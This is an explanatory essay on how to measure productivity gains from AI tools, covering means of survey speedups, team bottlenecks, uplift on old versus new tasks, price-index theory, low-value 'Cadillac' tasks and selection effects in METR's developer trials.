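Surveys produce one speedup per person, and a few very large answers can dominate the average. Suppose nine of ten employees report a speedup factor of 1.5 and the tenth reports 8. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tenth employee answers 80 instead, perhaps because they are thinking only of the task where AI helped most.

| Summary of the ten answers | Tenth answer is 8 | Tenth answer is 80 |
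|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.15 | 9.35 |
| Geometric mean | 1.77 | 2.23 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A smaller example is Anthropic's survey of 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The mean productivity gain was 152 percent and the median was 100 percent. The highest answer was 700 percent, and without it the mean would have been about 115 percent. The later figure of roughly 4 for Claude Mythos Preview is a geometric mean of staff answers, according to Anthropic's system card. It is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier mean or median.

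Very large reported speedups are also the least reliable, because a small error in the time saved changes a large speedup factor a lot. METR reported medians in its 2026 survey of technical workers and suspected that especially high answers were overstated.

The median also has a weakness, because it would be the same if the large answers were true. If the tenth employee really is eight times as productive, and all ten work independently on things of equal value, together they produce 2.15 times as much as before. The arithmetic mean is correct here because each person's hours are fixed and their outputs add up, whereas in the programmer example the work was fixed and the times added up. If some people produced more than others before AI, their speedups need more weight.

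Published comparisons sometimes mix these summaries. In METR's trial, developers remembered an average time saving of 20 percent. Becker and colleagues calculated this as an arithmetic mean, weighted by the number of tasks each developer finished, but compared it with a slowdown estimated from logarithms. The difference in method hardly affects the conclusion because the two figures are 39 percentage points apart. It would matter more if they were, say, 15 and 20 percent.

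### Teams with a bottleneck

Averaging individual speedups no longer gives the team's speedup when one person's output is another person's input. Suppose five programmers each write one code change a day, five colleagues each review one, and the team ships five. AI then makes the writers ten times as fast and doesn't help the reviewers. The arithmetic mean of the ten individual speedups is 5.5 and the geometric mean is 3.16, but the team still ships five changes a day, and the review queue grows by 45 a day.

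When everybody's role is fixed, the slowest stage limits a company's output. If the company makes that stage four times as fast, output rises only until it reaches the limit of the next slowest stage. A survey that accurately measures each employee's speedup can therefore be a poor guide to how much the company's output has risen.

Records from software teams are consistent with this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. The data come from ordinary work, not a randomized trial, so AI may not be the only cause.

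Organizations can move staff and money to a bottleneck, so it need not cancel the whole gain. In the example, the team could keep one writer, who now produces ten changes a day, and have the other nine people review. It would then ship nine changes a day instead of five, which is 1.8 times as many. If people could split their days freely between the two jobs, the figure would be 1.82, which is again the harmonic mean. Moving people therefore raises the team's speedup from 1 to at most 1.82, still far below 5.5. The harmonic mean already accounts for moving the time AI saves to wherever it is needed.

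To get more than that, the team has to change the proportions of the work, for example by reviewing only the riskier changes. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two kinds of work. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, gives a formula for the gain when people divide their time as well as possible. If AI makes one kind of work, with time share w, g times as fast and does not help with the rest, the gain is:

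U = [w × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − w)]^(1/(σ − 1))

This formula gives the harmonic mean when σ is 0, the geometric mean as σ approaches 1, and the arithmetic mean when σ is 2. The table applies it to a job in which AI makes half the work ten times as fast. For comparison, the second column shows the gain if everyone keeps dividing their time as before.

| σ | Gain if nobody changes how they spend their time | Gain if people divide their time as well as possible | Time then spent on the faster work |
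|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 5.5 | 91% |

Moving people to the bottleneck works best only in the rows where σ is below 1, and there the gain stays below the geometric mean. When σ is above 1, the slower work is not much of a bottleneck, and people do better to move towards the work that AI has made fast. The arithmetic mean of individual speedups is therefore a fair estimate for a team only if its kinds of work can replace each other quite easily, or if its members work independently.

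Whether a company can get from the second column of the table to the third depends on the bottleneck. Programmers can often switch to reviewing code, but they cannot replace missing chips, and a company can buy chips only as fast as suppliers deliver them. Work that depends on one person's judgment is harder still to spread out. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models AI-assisted work with this limit, treating the parts of a task that are new to the AI as the untouched share in Amdahl's law. More agents do not shorten those parts, because a human has to think them through in sequence. Adding people also creates more communication work, and the paper cites Brooks's law, by which this burden grows with the square of the number of people added to a late software project. These are assumptions of the model, and its simulations only work out what follows from them.

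If AI models improve every few months and retraining staff or reorganizing a department takes a year, a company may spend most of its time somewhere between the two columns. If it clears the queue by hiring more reviewers, part of the extra output comes from the new staff rather than from AI.

Computer scientists had a similar argument about parallel computing. In 1988, John Gustafson objected that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed problem size, while people with more processors tend to solve bigger problems. According to *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications*, he wanted to measure speedup on problems that grow with the machine. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the same idea to AI agents, which can let people take on more routine work in the same time, even if they don't finish a fixed project much sooner.

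Anthropic's code output suggests that something like this has happened there. Kwa shows that if researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and always needed code and other work in the same proportion, even infinitely fast coding could at most double their code output. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase, so Kwa concludes that coding and other work cannot be strict complements, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He also acknowledges that part of the increase may be wordier code, or code of too little value to write by hand.

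## When AI changes which tasks people do

When AI makes a kind of work faster, people tend to do more of it. An engineer who used to write four code changes a day may now write eight, including some that would not have been worth the time before. The speedup on the old workload then differs from the speedup on the new one, and neither necessarily equals the increase in the value of the work.

In its May 2026 note, METR put the three measures in order:

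uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

To state this exactly, let A be the set of tasks a person does in a day without AI, and B the set the same person does in an equally long day with AI. Some tasks in B may not involve AI at all. The definitions are:

Uplift on old tasks = time for A without AI / time for A with AI

Value uplift = value of B / value of A

Uplift on new tasks = time for B without AI / time for B with AI

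### Documents and pull requests

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

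With AI, the old tasks would take 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33 percent. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50 percent.

The value uplift depends on what the work is worth. METR assumes that the value of a day with D documents and P pull requests is:

V = √(D × P)

The value is √(4 × 4) = 4 without AI and √(4 × 8) = 5.66 with it. The ratio is √2, or 1.41, so the value uplift is 41 percent.

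This value function also explains why the engineer keeps dividing the day equally. If h is the number of hours spent on documents, the value of a day with AI is √(h × 2 × (8 − h)), which is highest at h = 4. Without AI the factor 2 disappears, but the best h is still 4. Under a Cobb-Douglas function like this one, a speedup changes how much people produce but not how they divide their time.

In METR's wider case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer completes 0.8 pull requests a day without AI and four with it, so value rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a factor of √5. The last row of the table covers pull requests that take 100 hours without AI.

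| Speedup factor for pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 100 | +98% | +900% | +4,950% |

Because documents took half the day, Amdahl's law caps the uplift on old tasks at +100 percent, but not the uplift on new tasks, which has no such limit. The choice of measure hardly matters for small speedups. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates that making half of someone's work 1.1 times as fast raises output by about 5 percent, whether the elasticity of substitution is 0 or 2.

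### Why the order holds

The proof compares what people chose with what they could have chosen. With AI, the engineer can do the old day's work in six hours, so eight hours are enough for 1.33 times as much of everything. That would be 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 5.33. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least 5.33. Value uplift is therefore at least 1.33.

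Applying the same reasoning to the day without AI gives the upper limit. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two thirds of it, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That would have been worth 3.77, but the engineer preferred four of each, worth 4. The old day's work must therefore be worth at least two thirds as much as the new day's, so value has grown by a factor of at most 1.5.

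Neither step depends on the square root or on there being only two kinds of task. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the result for any number of tasks under three main conditions:

- People choose the most valuable set of tasks they have time for.
- They know how much AI speeds up each task.
- Doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

The last condition often fails because real work has diminishing returns. A team rarely gets twice the benefit from twice as many documents, for example. If doing twice as much of everything were worth only 1.41 times as much, the value of the engineer's day in the first example would rise by 19 percent, which is less than the uplift on old tasks.

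One remedy is to express value in time, by asking how many times as long someone would need without AI to produce work of the same value. In the example with diminishing returns, the answer is still 1.41. In its 2026 survey, METR asked technical workers about value this way, separately from speed. However, when returns diminish unevenly across tasks, the answer can depend on whether the person must match the value of the old day's work or the new day's. Cunningham and Whitfill show that both versions give the same answer as the plain ratio of values if the last condition holds.

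### What can reverse the order

This order may not hold when people don't choose their tasks to maximize value. Suppose company policy requires the engineer to spend seven hours a day on documents, although AI only speeds up pull requests. The engineer writes seven documents and two pull requests, which would take nine hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is 9/8, or about +13 percent, while the uplift on old tasks is still +33 percent. Value falls from 4 to √(7 × 2) = 3.74, so the value uplift is −6 percent, the lowest of the three.

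METR lists several reasons why real choices may differ from the best ones. People act on the speedup they perceive, which can differ from the real one. They may also use AI where it doesn't yet help because they want to learn or expect it to improve. There is also no standard way to divide work into tasks, so analysts can disagree about whether a longer report is the same task as before.

The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and someone with that belief could shift work toward the wrong tasks. Kwa attributes part of the mistake to inexperience with AI, but he also expects people to spend more time on code because writing it with AI is fun. He thinks such distortions probably grow with uplift.

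### The parallel with price indices

Statisticians who measure inflation face the same problem, because shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper. The hours a task takes are like its price, a working day is like a budget, and AI is like a price cut on some goods.

A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old shopping basket at new and old prices. A Paasche index does the same for the new basket. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs defined the true cost of living as the ratio of the lowest costs of reaching the same standard of living at new and old prices. An uplift is the inverse of one of these indices, with time in place of money, because it divides the time needed before AI by the time needed with it.

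| Index | Value in the first example | Matching uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres, old basket | 6/8 = 0.75 | Old tasks, 1.33 |
| Konüs, same standard of living | 0.71 | Value, 1.41 |
| Paasche, new basket | 8/12 = 0.67 | New tasks, 1.5 |

A Laspeyres index overstates the rise in the cost of living because it leaves out what people save by switching to cheaper goods. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, calls this substitution bias. The bias disappears only if people buy goods in fixed proportions whatever the prices. Similarly, value uplift equals the uplift on old tasks if the person's tasks are perfect complements.

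Price theory also has a scaling condition, homothetic preferences, which implies that richer people buy more of everything in the same proportion. Diewert notes that evidence contradicts this. Without this condition, the Laspeyres index is an upper limit only for the cost of the old standard of living, and the Paasche index is a lower limit only for the cost of the new one. Konüs proved that the true index still lies between Laspeyres and Paasche for some basket between the old and the new.

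If the two limits are close together, Diewert recommends their geometric mean, the Fisher index, as an approximation to the true cost of living. In METR's examples, the Fisher index exactly equals the value uplifts calculated above. The geometric mean of 1.33 and 1.5 is √2, and that of 1.67 and 3 is √5. The match is exact because METR's square-root function belongs to a family for which the index gives the true answer. For other value functions it is only an approximation, and an analyst needs records of both the old and new tasks to calculate it.

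Analysts often know what share of someone's time a kind of work takes in only one period. Cunningham worked out how this affects the estimate when the share is 10 percent and AI makes the work five times as fast.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain if 10% is the time share before AI | Gain if 10% is the time share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
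| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

Easier substitution makes the gain larger if 10 percent is the share of time before AI, because people can move more of their time to the faster work, but smaller if it is the share with AI. If σ is 2 and people now spend 10 percent of their time on the faster work, they must have spent only about 2 percent on it before, which suggests that they had good alternatives. An analyst who knows both time shares and the speedup factor can work out σ and then the gain, assuming that σ is constant.

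### Claude's effect on the whole economy

Anthropic's 2025 estimate of how much Claude could raise US productivity depends heavily on the choice of measure. To produce the estimate, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long the work would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI.

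They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the tasks by working time and wages. They assumed that AI did not speed up tasks missing from the sample. The table below shows the three measures for the inputs given earlier, an 80 percent time saving (a factor of 5) on 11 percent of the work. The last column spreads each gain over ten years.

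| Measure | Calculation | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5) | 10% | 0.9% |
| Value uplift if σ is 1 | 5^0.11 | 19% | 1.8% |
| Uplift on new tasks if σ is 1 | 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 | 44% | 3.7% |

The middle figure is higher than METR's 17 percent because 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177 is a difference in logarithms, which converts to an ordinary gain of 19 percent. The Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the top and bottom rows, gives 26 percent, so it has limits as a shortcut to the middle figure.

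Tamkin and McCrory used Hulten's theorem to get their figure of 1.8 percent a year. Under the theorem, the overall gain from a small improvement is the speedup on a task times that task's share of the total, whatever the elasticity. A fivefold speedup is not small, so using the theorem here amounts to assuming that σ is 1 and time shares stay the same.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation with other elasticities of substitution (σ) between the tasks within an occupation. The annual gain was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points with σ at 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 with σ at 1.5. The choice of which tasks to count as faster mattered more. The report counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times raised the estimate from 1.8 to roughly 5 percentage points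 a year.

METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though the time shares describe work before AI, which might suggest it is too low. This is because each O*NET task is a group of different tasks. One of them covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Claude may write a particular memo five times as fast without speeding up everything else in that group.

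Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on letters that Claude can't speed up. After getting Claude, the worker spends nine hours on letters and one hour on summaries that would have taken five hours by hand. This group of tasks still takes ten hours, and every conversation with Claude shows a factor of 5, so the estimate treats all ten hours as five times as productive. The true gain could be close to zero, because it is the value of the summaries minus the value of the letters the worker no longer writes. METR concludes that if people switch enough within groups, the value uplift could be arbitrarily small whatever the speedup in the conversations. Appel and colleagues' range of elasticities doesn't address this problem, because it concerns switching between O*NET tasks.

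There are also simpler reasons to expect a lower figure. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledged that they could not see time spent checking or improving the work after a conversation ended, and that people probably bring Claude the tasks it is best at. Most of the randomized trials they cited found smaller savings. If AI saved 40 percent of the time on the same tasks instead of 80 percent, the gain with σ at 1 would be about 6 percent. Appel and colleagues discounted the savings by how often Claude succeeded, which reduced the annual gain from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for chat conversations and 1.0 for business use through Anthropic's programming interface.

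### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick, and whose value is far below what the time saving suggests. Cunningham compares this to making a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota, instead of making all cars cheaper. If the price of a Cadillac falls from $60,000 to $30,000, someone who would have bought a $30,000 Toyota now gets a car that used to cost twice as much. But they weren't willing to pay the extra $30,000 before, so the gain is worth less than $30,000 to them.

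He gives a hypothetical example from his own work, in which he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. He seems to be doing 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day, and the uplift on new tasks is about 99 percent. But if he had always spent five minutes a day on such reviews, the uplift on old tasks would be about 1 percent, and the value uplift would be about 5 percent with σ at 1.

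Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code only when the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough to make it worthwhile. His choices therefore put rough bounds on the apps' value to him, between the time they take now and the time they would have taken when he last decided against building them. The months of work they would have taken without AI are a poor measure of that value.

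The estimated gain can depend heavily on which tasks are compared. Suppose someone uses AI to build 20 apps a year at an hour each. Without AI, each app would have taken 100 hours, and the person built none until the time needed fell below two hours. Comparing the time for the new tasks with and without AI gives a saving of 1,980 hours a year. But each app was worth at most two hours of the person's time and took one hour to build, so the real gain is at most 20 hours a year. Comparing only the old tasks gives no gain, because they included no apps.

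This pattern also conflicts with the formulas that assume a constant σ, because demand for the apps stays at zero while the time needed to make one falls from months to hours, and then jumps. Cunningham argues that large time savings are better measured with a demand curve, which shows how much of a task people do at each amount of time it requires. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the new time requirement and the old one.

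Cadillac tasks still have some value. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He reasons that if AI makes such work at most 25 times as fast and people still choose to do it, work that would have taken an hour by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of their ordinary coding. This assumes that people spend their time sensibly.

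Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and suggest that they partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. They don't estimate how much of the gap these tasks explain. A separate problem is that the time a task would take without AI is undefined if people could not have done it without AI in any amount of time.

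### Measuring only the tasks people choose to do with AI

The speedup factors of about 1.5 to 13 in METR's transcript study cover only tasks that its seven participants chose to do with Claude Code, so they measure uplift on a selected part of the new tasks.

The analyst measured the time spent by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several sessions. One language model then summarized the transcripts, and another estimated how long the successful work would have taken without AI. The second model was told to leave out failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

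The model's estimates of time without AI were rough. When the analyst compared them with 34 human estimates, they were typically within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup for a few days, and all their estimates were below the study's figures. One reason may be that people are faster at their own specialty than a generic experienced engineer would be.

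Even with perfect time estimates, the study would describe only part of the working day. In METR's illustration, a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, this day would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5. That is still an uplift on new tasks, and the value uplift could be lower.

In a METR sample of eight code changes by one person, about three and a half were work that the person would not have done without AI. These made up roughly 47 percent of the time the whole sample was estimated to take without AI. If such work were worth nothing, a measured factor of 10 would fall to 5.3. The sample is far too small to correct the study's figures, but it shows that the adjustment could be large. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have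 been done otherwise.

The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Working with several agents may make people more productive, or it may mostly let them finish more low-value tasks. The transcripts don't show which, because they contain no measure of value.

Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three language models to estimate how long each accepted code change by 41 core contributors would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, by these estimates, on 2 percent of their working days. A year later, they did so on 8 percent. Counting only accepted changes leaves out the private tools and discarded experiments that transcripts include. Epoch AI nevertheless treats the estimates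 as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

This problem also partly affects randomized trials. Participants in METR's 2025 trial had mostly not been using AI before, so the tasks they listed were close to old tasks. Developers who use AI every day will list tasks they chose with AI in mind, and Cunningham points out that this makes trials from different years hard to compare. In the follow-up trial (METR 2026), some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks because of AI agents, and METR warned that differences in time might therefore not reflect differences in value.

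To measure value more directly, Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would do with and without AI, or adding a small delay to each task and seeing which ones they drop. If someone drops a task because it takes five more minutes, the task was worth little more to them than the time it already took with AI, even if it would have taken a week without it.

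## Tasks people could not do without AI

A task has no speedup factor if the person could not have done it without AI. If someone who can't program has an AI agent build an app in two hours, the formula is missing the time the task would have taken without AI. An analyst can use the time an expert would have taken, but this may be hundreds of hours for an app the person would not have worked on for even a day.

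### Why the time without AI may be missing

People might not have done a task before AI for any of several reasons. The reason affects how to estimate the time the task would have taken without AI, and whether that time is a guide to the task's value.

Some tasks are beyond the person's skill. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, including a backend engineer, who works on the parts of a program that users don't see. This engineer had built a complex user interface with Claude and could not have done it alone, "definitely not on time". An interface specialist could have, and studies that use language models to estimate time savings base their estimates on such specialists. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the model was instructed to estimate the time an experienced engineer who already knew the project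 would need. Epoch AI gave its models similar instructions. This method always produces a finite time-savings factor, but when the user is a beginner, the factor compares a beginner with AI to an expert without it.

Without AI, some other tasks are possible only after long study. Suppose someone would need 300 hours to learn a programming language and 100 hours to write a program in it, and with AI the program takes 4 hours. The first program would have taken 400 hours without AI, so its speedup factor is 100. If the person wrote ten such programs, the average without AI would be 130 hours per program, a factor of 32.5. An estimate based on an expert excludes the learning time and gives a factor of 25. The person would also have gained a skill by studying the language, and may not gain it in four hours with AI.

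People could do many tasks without AI but never found them worth the time. Anthropic's staff mentioned interactive data dashboards and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. An analyst may be able to estimate well how long such a task would take without AI, but the person would not have spent that time.

Without AI, a task may also need a team because it has a tight deadline or requires several specialties. One Anthropic researcher had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to a problem at the same time. If ten people would have finished such a job in a 40-hour week, and one person with AI finishes it in 4 hours, AI cuts labor by a factor of 100 (from 400 hours to 4) but time to completion by a factor of 10 (from 40 hours to 4). Epoch AI also found days on which one contributor did more than 24 hours' worth of work, which would have required a team without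 AI.

Someone who could have finished a task in 400 hours and chose not to must have thought it worth less than 400 hours of other work. But if they lacked the skill to do it, their not having done it isn't evidence that the task has little value. METR acknowledges that measures of speed can miss how AI makes more valuable tasks possible.

### A 400-hour task in a 40-hour week

Suppose a person works 40 hours a week and now spends 4 of them on a task that would have taken 400 hours by hand. AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours of work. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 436 hours, so:

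Uplift on new tasks = (36 + 400) / 40 = 10.9

Now suppose the person would have spent at most 8 hours on the task, which makes 8 hours their reservation time. They may have turned the task down, for example, when an earlier tool could have cut it to just over 8 hours. The task is then worth at most 8 hours of their ordinary work. The week is worth at most 44 such hours, compared with 40 before AI:

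Value uplift ≤ (36 + 8) / 40 = 1.1

The gain could be smaller, or zero if the task is worth only the 4 hours it takes. If extra hours of ordinary work bring less and less value, 4 more of them add less than a tenth to the value of the week's work. The uplift on old tasks is exactly 1, because the person did not do this task before.

The table shows how the uplift on new tasks changes with the estimate of how long they would take without AI. The limit on value uplift is 1.1 in every row.

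| Time the task would take without AI | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.1 |
| 40 hours | 1.9 |
| 400 hours | 10.9 |
| 4,000 hours | 100.9 |
| Impossible | Undefined |

A better estimate of the reservation time would therefore improve the estimate of value, but a better estimate of the time without AI would not. The reservation time can be long. If the person lacked the skill but would have been willing to spend 200 hours to get the same result, the same calculation gives (36 + 200) / 40, or 5.9.

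METR expected to find many large speedups on work of little value in its 2026 survey of technical workers. In its example, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speedup for the whole week is then at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website adds little value. The median respondent reported a speedup of 3 and, depending on the question, a value gain of 1.4 to 2. METR was surprised that the gap between speedup and value gain was not larger.

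### How economists value new goods

Statisticians who compile price indices face the same problem when a new product appears. The product has no price in the earlier period, just as the task has no completion time without AI. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed using the lowest price at which no one would have bought the product, which economists call the reservation price. Diewert and Feenstra explain in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (2022) that the ordinary index methods then apply, and the fall from the reservation price to the actual price counts like any other price cut.

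The reservation time for a task is the most hours a person would give up to have it done. If they do the task repeatedly, each repetition has its own reservation time. Suppose a person makes four dashboards with AI in an hour each, and would have given up at most 8 hours for the first, 4 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth. Together the dashboards are worth 15 hours and take 4, so the gain is 11 hours. An analyst who asked only about the first dashboard and applied the answer to all four would overestimate the gain at 28 hours.

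The practical problem, according to Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2019), in *Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem*, is how to determine reservation prices. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, derived a correction that doesn't need them, and applied it to six kinds of manufactured goods that the United States imported. It assumes a CES function and uses only the share of spending that goes to new products, s, and the elasticity of substitution, σ. With hours in place of money, and no other changes in speed, the correction becomes:

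Gain = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)) − 1

In the 40-hour week, s is 4/40, or 0.1. If σ is 2, the gain is 1/0.9 − 1, or 11.1 percent, which is close to the 10 percent that follows from a reservation time of 8 hours.

The reservation price under a CES function is infinite, because people buy at least a little of every product at any price. Feenstra (2009) shows in *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition* that the gain from a new product is still finite if σ is above 1, because purchases shrink fast enough as the price rises to limit the total benefit. If σ is 1 or less, every product is essential, meaning that the whole set is worth nothing if any one is missing, so adding a missing product brings an infinite gain.

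Cunningham gives figures for work that takes 10 percent of a person's time with AI. The next table extends them to larger speedups and to work that was impossible without AI. The last column uses Feenstra's correction.

| σ | Gain if AI makes the work 5 times as fast | Gain if 100 times as fast | Gain if impossible without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 261% | Infinite |
| 1 | 17.5% | 58% | Infinite |
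| 2 | 8.7% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

When σ is 2 or more, it makes almost no difference whether a task would have taken 100 times as long without AI or was impossible. The top two rows can't describe a task that was impossible before AI, because they would imply that a person's work had no value without that task. So if the CES function fits at all, anyone who did useful work before AI must have a σ above 1 for the new task.

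Diewert and Feenstra warn that the correction may overstate the gain because it assumes an infinite reservation price, which seems too high. The economist Jerry Hausman's more cautious method replaces the demand curve with a straight line that touches it at the current price. With a 10 percent share, this lowers the estimated gain from 11.1 to 2.8 percent when σ is 2, and from 2.7 to 1.1 percent when σ is 5.

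Diewert and Feenstra also compared methods using three years of sales of 19 kinds of frozen orange juice at one Chicago-area store. Their estimate of the gain from new varieties was about six times as large with the CES function as with a more flexible function that has finite reservation prices. If the choice of function matters that much with detailed sales records, estimates based on rough records of people's hours should have wide margins of error.

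Feenstra's full formula also subtracts for products that disappear. If the person in the example gave up tasks that used to take one hour a week, the gain with σ at 2 would fall from 11.1 to 8.3 percent. Broda and Weinstein estimated the US gain from new import varieties at 2.6 percent of GDP in 2001, but Feenstra points out that they made no allowance for domestic varieties that the imports may have displaced.

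### Choosing a number in practice

The simplest option is to drop tasks that have no meaningful time without AI. In the example, this leaves 36 hours of work that AI doesn't affect, so the factor is 1 and up to 10 percent of extra value goes uncounted. Dropping such tasks usually makes the figure too low, and the error grows as people do more work that used to be impossible. The figure is too high if the new tasks are worth less than the time they take, perhaps because people do them for fun.

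Another option is to cap the factor that any one task can contribute. A cap of 10 counts the 4 hours as 40 and gives (36 + 40) / 40, or 1.9. A cap of 2 gives 1.1, which is right only because the reservation time happens to be twice the actual time. Caps tend to overstate uplift for tasks that people barely wanted and understate it for necessary work that AI has made 50 times as fast.

Caps keep a few extreme estimates from dominating an average. Epoch AI did something similar by grouping all days with 48 or more hours' worth of work into one top category. On a typical code change, the highest of its three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so finer distinctions at the top would have meant little.

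Asking people for the most time they would have spent on a task comes closest to what the value calculation needs. It works even for tasks beyond their skill, because they can say how long they would have been willing to spend if they had known how. But the question is hypothetical, and people may overrate something they have just made, which would make their answers too high. Their answers are too low when most of the benefit goes to others. For example, an engineer might be willing to spend only 8 hours building a tool that saves colleagues 100 hours.

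Researchers can also ask what people would pay to keep AI, so they don't have to divide the work into tasks. The median respondent to METR's survey would have given up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If salaries matched the value of people's work, 71 percent of that value would remain without AI, and the uplift would be 1 / 0.71, or 1.41. An uplift of 1.41 is at the bottom of the range respondents gave when METR asked about value.

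METR considers this weak evidence. Employers receive most of the benefit of extra output, so employees' answers may be too low. METR also used a language model to estimate salaries, and some respondents would have given up more than their estimated pay. Answers may be too high if people are paying to avoid tedious work. Anthropic's staff said they would not have enjoyed doing 44 percent of the work they did with Claude, and avoiding it is worth something to them even if output stays the same. METR suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, and asking employers as well as employees.

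An analyst can also value the output directly, for example by its sales or number of users. This tends to miss internal tools and work that becomes valuable much later. It also overstates the gain if the analyst credits AI with the full value of the result and ignores what the person would otherwise have done with the time. If a result is worth 8 hours and took 4, the gain is 4 hours. The price a contractor would have charged is a poor measure of the output's value because, like the 400 hours, it is an amount that nobody chose to spend.

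Checking output can still expose large exaggerations. METR examined the seven respondents who had put their value gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, it thought AI agents were probably doing an impressive amount of productive work, but suspected that the respondent had produced more output without adding much more value.

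### What developers withheld from METR's second trial

Participants in an experiment may drop tasks before researchers see them. This happened in METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial, which it described in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

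Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers METR surveyed said they were withholding some tasks from its study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers didn't take part because they were unwilling to do half their work without AI.

On the tasks that remained, AI saved returning developers 18 percent of the time and new recruits 4 percent, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks these savings are probably lower bounds, because the missing developers and tasks are likely the ones AI helps most.

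Even one withheld task could make a large difference to the measured speedup. Suppose a developer submits tasks that would take 40 hours without AI and 38.4 with it, and withholds a task that would take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Including that task raises the speedup factor from 40 / 38.4, or 1.04, to 60 / 40.4, or 1.49. The bias across the whole trial is probably smaller, since METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks are missing.

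The correction is this large only if the developer would otherwise have done the withheld task by hand. If the task was optional and worth at most 5 hours, the value uplift is no more than 45 / 40.4, or 1.11. Developers may be reluctant to do a task without AI because it is necessary but tedious, or because it isn't worth doing by hand. The results are therefore a more reliable lower bound on time saved than on value.

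Some developers were also less likely to finish their randomly assigned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, the average time without AI is too low, which again understates the speedup. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, so the times aren't always for equivalent work.

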